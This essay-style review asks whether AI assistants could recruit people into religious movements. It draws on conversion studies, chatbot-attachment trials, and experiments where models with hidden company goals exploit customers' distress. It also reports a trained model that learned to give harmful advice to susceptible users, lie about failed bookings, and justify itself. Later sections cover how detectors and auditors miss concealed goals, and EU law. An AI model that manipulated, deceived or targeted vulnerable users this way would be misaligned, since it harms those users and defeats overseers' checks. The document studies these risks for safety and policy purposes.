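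Snow and Phillips reply that these people had not converted to the UFO group. They were already seekers, and saw joining as another stage of their search. If they had ever converted, it was to a general belief in things like reincarnation, spirits and psychic powers, before they heard of Bo and Peep.

Balch and Taylor had already reached the same view as Snow and Phillips from what members told them, so that reply is not just a refusal to count people who joined without a bond. Most members looked back on their earlier lives with some affection, whereas converts often describe theirs as wretched. Many doubted the message for as long as they belonged. When they lost interest, they stopped talking about UFOs and said the experience had helped them grow, as they had said of their previous spiritual adventures. Balch and Taylor suggest that people may need strong support from a group only when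 they have to replace their beliefs with very different ones.

Dramatic behaviour is also an unreliable sign of changed beliefs. Balch took part in a UFO group and concluded, in *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult* (1980), that members had quickly learned a role, and that their personalities, values and beliefs had changed much less than their conduct. The same problem affects Lofland and Stark's work, because they identified total converts by their behaviour.

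Judging by the UFO group, an AI might recruit some seekers without befriending them if the movement taught something close to what they already believed. That would be enough for an organiser who wanted followers and didn't mind whether they had converted. Recruitment could still be difficult. Most of the meetings that followers held on their own drew only insults or, at best, interested questions. New members were also most likely to leave in their first week, usually because they were lonely or could not cut themselves off from friends and relatives.

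### Attachment to a chatbot

People can become attached to a chatbot within weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied 2,028 British adults assigned to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had their own experiences, while the cold ones were formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned whether each person discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could use their earlier conversations.

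On 100-point scales, people with warm models felt about 10 points more understood than people with cold ones, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. The sadness increased over the month, but the feeling of being understood declined. The warm models also became less engaging, and their lead over the cold ones fell from 11 points to 4. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model.

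This attachment is different from Lester's to Miss Lee. His bond seems to have deepened as she answered his questions, while these participants increasingly disliked parting from something they felt understood them less and less. An attachment like that might keep someone coming back, but the trial doesn't show whether it would also make them accept a doctrine.

Memory had little effect on how people saw the model, though they could easily tell whether it remembered them. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. Memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable they found the model. It shifted their view of the model from tool towards friend by about 3 points, while warmth shifted it by more than 14. Even among people whose model remembered nothing, warm models seemed more personalised.

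Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of personal data more directly. Their 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions. A second group's chatbot received a description of the person based on a long survey about their life, habits and personality. A control group's chatbot had no personal information.

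Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. People in the first two groups noticed that the chatbot knew more about them, but they did not feel significantly closer to it than people in the third group did.

After the first session, people in those two groups were also less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them before they have built up any rapport. This could be true of the survey group, but it can't explain the result in the memory group, because on the first day there were no earlier sessions to remember. The advice itself may have been different, because both groups' chatbots had instructions on how to personalise their answers and the control group's did not. Everyone became more willing to take advice as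 the week went on, and the survey group partly caught up.

The two studies suggest that an AI can form something like a bond with a user and hardly needs a history of that user to do it. That weakens the profiling argument, in which the AI's advantage over human recruiters comes from that history. But several years of memory may feel different from five days or four weeks of it, and an assistant that remembered a person's late father might affect them in ways that a summary of a recent session could not.

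The contact in these studies was also brief. Twenty ten-minute conversations total three hours and twenty minutes, which may be less time than many of Bo and Peep's recruits spent with the group before joining. An assistant on a phone could easily offer more contact because it is available at any hour, as Miss Lee was once she had moved in.

There is some sign that such conversations could affect ties with other people. By the end of the DeepMind study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people than they were at the start, but the survey group had not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. But everybody in the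 study talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether the same changes would have happened without one. Kirk and colleagues found that warm models had no effect on loneliness or social connection over the month. Someone who is reluctant to ask a friend for advice may also still have friends who would object to a conversion.

Even a strong attachment to an AI would differ from an affective bond in the 1965 sense, which is a tie to a member of the group. Miss Lee had brought the doctrine from Korea to the United States, and her converts could see how she lived. An AI has no home, career or family to leave behind, so its statements of belief may be less persuasive to someone deciding whether to leave theirs.

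### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Long contact might still change someone's beliefs gradually, even without a strong attachment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was doing so. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

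Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The difference probably has a lot to do with how much argument people heard. The open conversation was about the subject from the start, but the hidden persuader had to wait for it to come up, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may seldom mention economic policy.

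Long contact isn't the same as intensive interaction. Members of the 1965 group could connect anything to religion, so they didn't wait for someone to bring it up. An assistant that waited for its users to raise spiritual questions would have few openings, since less than 0.7% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample were about such questions. If it raised them itself, it would be persuading openly, and users could change the subject or close the app.

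An open conversation has a large effect at first, but much of it fades. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. A convert living in a shared house, by contrast, would have kept hearing the case from housemates.

Neither the 1-point nor the 21-point figure measures conversion. A person can change their mind about an economic policy and keep the same religion, job and friends. Averages also reveal little about rare events. If one person in 10,000 converted after eight weeks of hidden persuasion, an experiment of this size would most likely contain no converts, even if every participant were in the hidden-persuasion group.

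Conspiracy theories are somewhat closer to a worldview, because they offer a hidden explanation for events. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory. Afterwards, people whose AI had promoted the theory trusted AI more than people whose AI had argued against it. But the increase in belief disappeared when the researchers corrected the false claims.

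Lofland and Stark's converts were much harder to correct. When one of them, a soldier in Oklahoma, wrote to his family about the movement, his mother replied by calling him a fanatic. He was deeply hurt, but he remembered that other members had suffered similar rejections and that Miss Lee had said believers would be tested. He took the letter as further proof that he was on the right path. The movement had given him a way to explain objections and examples of other people who had faced them. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had only one conversation about one theory, so they had little to help them resist a correction.

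### Beliefs that grow out of long conversations

Some people may change their beliefs far more than the average participant in an experiment. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users, and reports of mental health crises that suggest some vulnerable people come to serious harm. In one of the online discussions described earlier, a person worried about a close friend who had become absorbed in ChatGPT while grieving. If someone became convinced, after months of such conversations, that they had a spiritual mission, it would be a serious counterexample to the 1965 model, because they would have come to that belief without being befriended by a human believer.

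If the conversations in an individual case survived, a reader could check whether the belief first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether the chatbot encouraged it or raised doubts. Encouragement is plausible because Anthropic found Claude too agreeable in 38% of guidance conversations about spirituality.

A collection of cases can't show how often chatbots cause such beliefs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 million people have long conversations with chatbots, and that one in 10,000 of them would develop a delusion each year even without chatbots. There would then be 5,000 new cases a year among these users even if chatbots caused none, and each would come with a long record of conversations. If chatbots doubled the risk, there would be 10,000 cases, and many of them would look just like the first 5,000. People who are becoming unwell may also talk to a chatbot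 more because they sleep badly or have fallen out with their friends. The cases that reach a court or a newspaper are likely to be the worst ones.

Researchers would need to know how many similar people talked to chatbots less, or to a less agreeable one, and what happened to them. Kirk and colleagues' trial makes such a comparison for one belief. After a month, people who had talked to warm models were about 5 points more inclined to believe AI is really conscious than people who had talked to cold ones. A single conversation made no significant difference. Most participants still thought AI is not conscious, and the warm models had claimed feelings and experiences, so the change is not very surprising. But it shows that repeated contact can shift a belief about what kinds of minds exist, even when nobody sets out to argue for it.

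A delusion would not necessarily be a conversion either. Someone can wrongly believe that a neighbour is spying on them and otherwise see the world as before. A delusion that replaced a person's whole view of the world would meet Lofland and Stark's definition of conversion, which doesn't require a group. A movement would still gain nothing unless the person came to believe its doctrine, and someone who develops a private revelation with a chatbot may be less willing than before to accept anyone else's.

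### Handing people over to a group

The other half of premise 6 avoids many of these difficulties. An AI could find people and talk to them, then introduce them to human members who would provide friendship and daily company.

Members' time would then limit how many people the group could convert, so a good profile would be much more valuable than it is when the AI does all the talking. Suppose members can look after 100 newcomers a year. If 9% join, as in Galanter's study of workshop guests, the group gains nine members. If a profile picked out people twice as likely to join, the group would gain 18 for the same work.

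The introduction to a religious group could be the weak point. Carol, the invented bookkeeper, knows hardly anyone in her new city, so few people nearby would talk her out of joining, and she might be glad of the company. But if she has grown attached to anyone during her evenings of questions, it is to the assistant, which can't come with her, so she would arrive knowing no one.

Mormon missionaries in Washington State succeeded with half of the people they met in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, but with only 7% or 8% of those whose names a member had passed on. An introduction by an AI would be more like passing on a name.

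## When fitting a message to a vulnerable person is exploitation

An AI that noticed Carol's loneliness and introduced her to a welcoming group might do her good. People in several respected professions also look for distress and choose when to speak. A hospital chaplain may visit a family soon after a death. A bereavement service may wait weeks before writing to the same family, when visiting relatives have gone home. A therapist who thinks a client's marriage is the real problem may not mention it until the client seems ready.

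These people fit what they say to the person and choose when to say it, much as an AI would in the profiling argument. The notifications that lifted junior doctors' moods also worked best after a bad week. So noticing that someone is unhappy and acting on it can't be wrong in itself. Anyone who thinks a recruiter might exploit Carol but a chaplain would not has to identify some other difference between them.

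### Five possible differences

The recruiter may be hiding something. In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Manipulation can cost people money, but they think it does deeper harm by making people's choices less their own. By this definition, a chaplain does not manipulate a family, because the family knows what chaplains do and can ask one to leave.

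Alternatively, the recruiter may get around the person's reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them think, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. Following *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), they count manipulation as a harm in itself, even if the attempt fails. The test is easy to apply too strictly. A chaplain who sits in silence with a widow gives her no facts or reasons, but this isn't manipulation, because it doesn't stop her from thinking.

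Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, use a narrower test. They count a reply as exploiting a customer if it uses a situation the customer has mentioned as a reason to accept an option, or to pressure them to decide now or stop asking other people. Expressing sympathy or explaining what something costs doesn't count.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo was more concerned with whose interest the influence serves. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), he argued that a company that records and designs almost every contact with its customers could learn when each one was most vulnerable and make its offer then. In one example, a person trying to stop snacking gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when they are least able to resist. The text may be honest about the sender and the doughnuts, but the shop has timed it to profit from a sale the customer is trying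 to avoid.

Finally, the person may not have agreed to this use of what they said. A client tells a therapist about a divorce to get help with it. Carol told her assistant about her job for much the same reason. Letting the assistant remember that conversation does not give a religious movement permission to search it for recruits.

All five tests were easier to apply when the persuader was human and had intentions. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues found that existing ideas of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They propose calling an AI manipulative if it acts as though it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person. People can use this definition without settling whether an AI really has intentions, and it can apply even if the AI's makers never wanted it to manipulate anyone.

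### Four approaches to Carol

Suppose that four invitations reach Carol in May:

- A former colleague knows that she is lonely and suggests a meditation group that the colleague enjoys.
- A church advertises a free supper to people who have just moved to the city. The advertisement carries the church's name.
- A political group campaigns against shop closures. Its organiser says who is calling, blames the government for the loss of Carol's job and presses her to join that evening, before she has heard any other explanation.
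- A religious movement secretly pays the company that runs Carol's assistant. When she asks about purpose, the assistant recommends the movement's weekend retreat, although without the payment it would have suggested free groups nearby.

| Test | Colleague | Church | Political group | Sponsored assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its aim | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weakens her reasoning | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
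| Uses a weakness as a reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Puts another interest first | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| Uses information without her agreement | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |

The colleague and the church both use Carol's isolation as a reason for her to come, and neither seems to exploit her. Knowing nobody is a good reason to go to a supper. The test should therefore also cover whether the weakness makes the offer better for her or only makes her easier to persuade. Loneliness makes company more valuable, but anger about losing her job doesn't make it any wiser to join a campaign tonight instead of next week.

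The political group shows that being honest about one's aim does not rule out exploitation. Carol knows who is calling and what they want, but the organiser still uses her anger to stop her thinking it over. A moneylender who openly charges desperate people ruinous interest would also pass the hidden-aim test.

The sponsored assistant could pass the reasoning test by telling Carol only true facts about the retreat. In the experiments on political persuasion, facts and evidence moved people most. But the sponsor's payment would determine which facts she heard. She would read a brochure from the movement with some suspicion, but she has no reason to suspect an assistant that has helped with her tax return for two years.

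Asking whose interest comes first works well for judging doughnut sales, but it is hard to apply to religious recruitment. When Lester, one of the early converts, looked for recruits at a retreat, he presumably believed that meeting the Messiah was the best thing that could happen to them. Whether he was serving their interest depends on whether the doctrine was true, and members and outsiders will never agree on that. We can still tell, without settling the question, that the group's members posed as seekers. We can also tell when recruiters from Shincheonji, the South Korean movement, withhold its name. The hidden-aim test is therefore more useful for conversion than for sales, because people who disagree about God can still agree on whether a recruiter lied.

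The consent test is too strict if it requires permission every time. Carol's colleague never asked permission to notice that she was lonely. Nissenbaum argues in her work on privacy that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and are wronged when someone uses it in a way that breaks those norms. Friends are supposed to act on each other's troubles, and someone who leaves contact details on a web page about grief, as people did through the company Gloo, has invited a reply. An assistant's users have some idea that it will use their history to answer them, but very little idea that a third party might use that history to recruit them.

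The sponsored assistant is the clearest case of exploitation here, because Carol doesn't know about the sponsor and the sponsor has changed the advice. Researchers can measure this kind of change, at least for everyday decisions, by asking a model for advice before and after giving it a sponsor's goal.

### Assistants with a goal the customer can't see

Jiang and colleagues did this with 15 models. They wrote 540 everyday decisions in 12 areas, including health, insurance, housing and family, each with two options. Every model first made each choice 20 times without being given a goal, and the researchers kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then told the model that the company running it wanted the customer to choose the other option. The customer could not see this instruction.

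Each customer's message contained one sentence about distress, shortage of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to talk to. In a matched message, the customer said the opposite, for instance that they had plenty of money. Two other language models labelled whether each of the 619,600 replies pushed the company's option and whether it exploited what the customer had said. They agreed less often about exploitation than about pushing. But when two human annotators agreed on a reply, the models' joint label matched theirs 96% of the time.

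The main measure, the targeting effect, is how much more a company's goal increases a model's exploitation of vulnerable customers than of other customers. As an invented example, suppose that giving a model the goal raises exploitation from 5% to 25% of replies to distressed customers, and from 4% to 14% of replies to calm ones. The rises are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the targeting effect is 10 points. Subtracting the rise for calm customers removes the part of the increase that comes from the goal making the model pushier with everyone.

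The table shows the targeting effect, in percentage points, for the nine models that anyone can download.

| What the customer mentioned | Model told the goal | Model also scored on success | Model told to hide the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Shortage of money | 10.4 | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 | −8.4 | −0.7 |
| Nobody to talk to | 0.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |

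Of the 15 models, 14 followed the company's goal and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to push it. Distress had the larger effect (14.5 points) when the company wanted to sell something more expensive or faster, while money trouble had the larger effect (12.7 points) when it wanted the customer to go without some protection, such as an inspection.

The nine models did not single out people with nobody to talk to. This may surprise readers who know the 1965 conversion model, in which weak outside ties make conversion easier. When the AI models did use a customer's isolation, they most often offered themselves as someone to depend on. That would matter more over months with one assistant than in the single replies Jiang and colleagues studied. None of the 12 areas was religion, so the results don't show how a model would treat someone asking about purpose.

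The commercial models varied widely. The newest Gemini model in the study pushed the company's option about 20 points more often when customers were distressed, and likewise when they were short of money. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31% of its replies, but less often with customers who were short of money, and it advised one such customer against the extra it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed, with a rate of at most 2.1% under any instruction. So a developer can build a capable assistant that refuses this kind of goal, but a movement that wanted a compliant one would still have plenty of other models to choose from.

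### A model that learned whom to mislead

In Jiang's study, someone had to give the assistant its goal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that a model could learn to target susceptible people without being told to (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as each user might. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both, then repeated the process with the updated model.

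In one setting, simulated users came to the model as they might to a therapist, with problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Some were susceptible, meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. The rest preferred sound advice. The model also received notes about each user, much like an assistant's stored memory, with hints about whether that person was easily led or made up their own mind.

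Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and kept giving the others appropriate advice. This pattern fits Carroll's definition of manipulation well, since the model acted as though it were pursuing high ratings and nobody had asked it to mislead anyone.

In another version, the notes mentioned no weakness and the groups differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use colour preference to tell them apart even faster. Removing obviously sensitive details from a user history would therefore not reliably prevent this kind of targeting, because harmless details can stand in for them.

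In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the rest of the conversation which users were susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. The model did target susceptible users, but imprecisely, so some of the others also received bad advice.

When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it doesn't prove that the model deceived itself. Even so, asking a model to explain its advice would be a poor way to detect that the advice is harmful.

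The 2% figure probably does not apply directly to real assistants. The users were simulated, and in the main experiment the notes made their characters fairly obvious. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour when they trained larger models, but did not repeat the 2% test on them. Real people's ratings would also be less consistent than a simulator's. Training an AI to convert people in the same way would be harder still, because a conversion may take a year or never happen, whereas a thumbs-up arrives within minutes.

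The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But when the model's task was booking tickets, this filtering stopped it from lying about failed bookings, and it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to notice.

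### What an outside auditor could catch

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the targeting. When Williams and colleagues ran these tests, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than it had before training. Such tests give average results, and the average user was getting good advice. An auditor who tried the model with 100 randomly chosen users would include two susceptible ones on average, with about a 13% chance of including none.

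Jiang and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recognise exploitation from a conversation without seeing the company's instructions. They trained small language models on labelled examples, then tested them on replies that pushed an option, half of which exploited the customer's situation. The best detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also saw the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models not trained for the task were right at most 62% of the time.

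The detectors missed more exploitation in replies to vulnerable customers than in replies to matched ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because a kind reply also mentions the customer's distress or lack of money, so replies that comfort and replies that pressure use mostly the same words. A program that monitored chaplains and recruiters would have the same difficulty.

In one test, 9.1% of replies both pushed an option and exploited the customer. A detector caught 67% of these, and 65% of the replies it flagged were real cases. Out of 1,000 replies, it would catch about 61 of the 91 bad ones and wrongly flag about 32 others, which would be good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read. In ordinary use, most replies would be harmless. If only one reply in 1,000 were exploitative, and the detector missed and wrongly flagged replies at the same rates, about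 2% of its flags would be right.

Detectors also did worse on a kind of vulnerability that was missing from their training examples. Detectors trained on three kinds and tested on a fourth correctly picked out the exploitative push from a pair, one exploitative and one ordinary, 73% of the time. The figure was 84% for detectors trained on the same amount of data covering all four kinds. Spiritual searching was not among the four, so a detector built for customer service might do even worse on Carol's conversations.

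Working out who was responsible was harder than recognising exploitation. A model sometimes pushes an option without being told to, so a bad reply doesn't show that the company wanted it. When the assistant was told to hide its goal, detectors trained only on open goals could barely tell its pushes from spontaneous ones. They ranked a pair correctly 61% of the time for downloadable models and 53% for commercial ones. Two human annotators did little better, getting 56% and 66% of such cases right. Adding examples with hidden goals to the training data raised the detectors' result for commercial models to 84%.

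Jiang and colleagues point out that platforms could require companies to register their commercial goals, which would replace this guesswork with a lookup. That would help only with companies that told the truth. An auditor could catch the others by comparing what the assistant told many users.

### Effects on people

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and Jiang and colleagues judged replies that no customer read, so neither study shows whether real people would have done what the assistant encouraged them to do.

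Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people. Participants faced invented problems about spending money or handling emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. Some had a neutral assistant, and others had one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option.

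In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden aim and 12.8% with the neutral assistant. The shares were higher for spending, at 61% or 62% with the hidden aim and 28% or 36% without it. The paper's abstract and results section give different figures for spending.

A third version of the assistant also had a set of established psychological tactics but did no better than the version with only a hidden aim. More than 80% of the people who talked to the assistant with only the hidden aim called it helpful. About 13% noticed something wrong without being asked in the spending problems, and 8% did in the emotional ones. Jiang and colleagues cite a later paper from the same group, published in September 2026, in which a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold.

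These results support the view that a hidden aim matters more than clever technique. They are weaker evidence about vulnerable people, because Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might put them at risk. Unemployed participants seemed more likely than those in full-time work to make harmful spending choices, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that argued for one side. In one AI group, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive.

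On public policy, the model used at least one of these techniques in 30.3% of replies when instructed to manipulate people and 8.8% when not. Yet the instruction made no significant difference to how many people changed their views, signed a petition or gave up part of a bonus. It did strengthen more people's existing views about investments and change more minds about supplements.

In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of belief, while disparaging other people and raising doubts about the person's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, because the model may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it was.

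Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable people to future research, and researchers have good reason to be careful with it. Many models will use a person's distress as a reason they should comply, and people often follow an assistant with a hidden aim, but none of these studies shows that mentioning the distress makes people more likely to follow the assistant. Mentioning it might put them off, as guilt seemed to. Researchers could test this fairly safely by inviting lonely people to a free walking group and varying whether the invitation mentions loneliness.

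Under the hidden-aim test, an assistant that tries to exploit Carol and fails has still wronged her, though the law is less strict.

### What European law covers

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act concern manipulation. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says both are meant to protect people's ability to make their own decisions.

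One ban in the EU AI Act covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It applies only if the AI's objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* add that the person must be susceptible because of one of the listed characteristics, so other vulnerabilities fall outside this ban.

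The ban doesn't mention grief or divorce. The Act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of a specific social or economic situation. Bereavement is not much like either, since it comes to people of every income and standing. The most natural reading is that neither grief nor divorce counts on its own. A divorce that left someone destitute might qualify, but only because of the poverty. An 85-year-old widow might qualify because of her age, if it made her easier to exploit. Carol has a better claim than most bereaved people, since losing her job is at least an economic event.

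Of the three personal conditions, only some turning points come close to falling under this ban. The ban gives no special protection to someone who has felt for twenty years that life should have gone differently, or to someone who is going from church to church looking for the truth.

The other ban protects everybody, including the bereaved. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies even if the company didn't intend the distortion, as long as the system is likely to cause it. One of the European Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. Carol's sponsored assistant might count as deceptive, since it presents paid advice as its own.

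However, this ban also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The guidelines mainly discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and a change of religion is not one of them. If Carol has a pleasant weekend at the retreat and goes home, the assistant has probably not broken Article 5, although it failed three of the five tests outright. If she gives the movement her savings, or breaks down after cutting off her family, a regulator would have a stronger case. The regulator would still have to show that the deception plausibly led to the harm and that the company could reasonably have foreseen it.

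A church that runs its own assistant openly faces less legal risk. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines treat influence as lawful persuasion when the system is transparent, supports free and informed consent, and complies with other laws.

Data protection law may be a bigger obstacle to seeker profiling, because it doesn't require proof of harm. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation usually needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use data that reveal a person's health or religious or philosophical beliefs. A profile that marks someone as searching for a religion would be hard to keep outside that rule.

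The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not widen its protection for vulnerable people. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amending regulation, published on 24 July, added new bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December. The bans cover apps that create fake nude images and AI that produces child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

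The amendment also left the timetable for the Act's transparency duties unchanged, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes. Those duties include telling people when they are dealing with an AI, but Carol already knows that her assistant is one, and that disclosure would not reveal who was paying for its advice. EU consumer law forbids businesses to disguise advertising, but a religious movement that invites people to a free retreat may not be selling anything.
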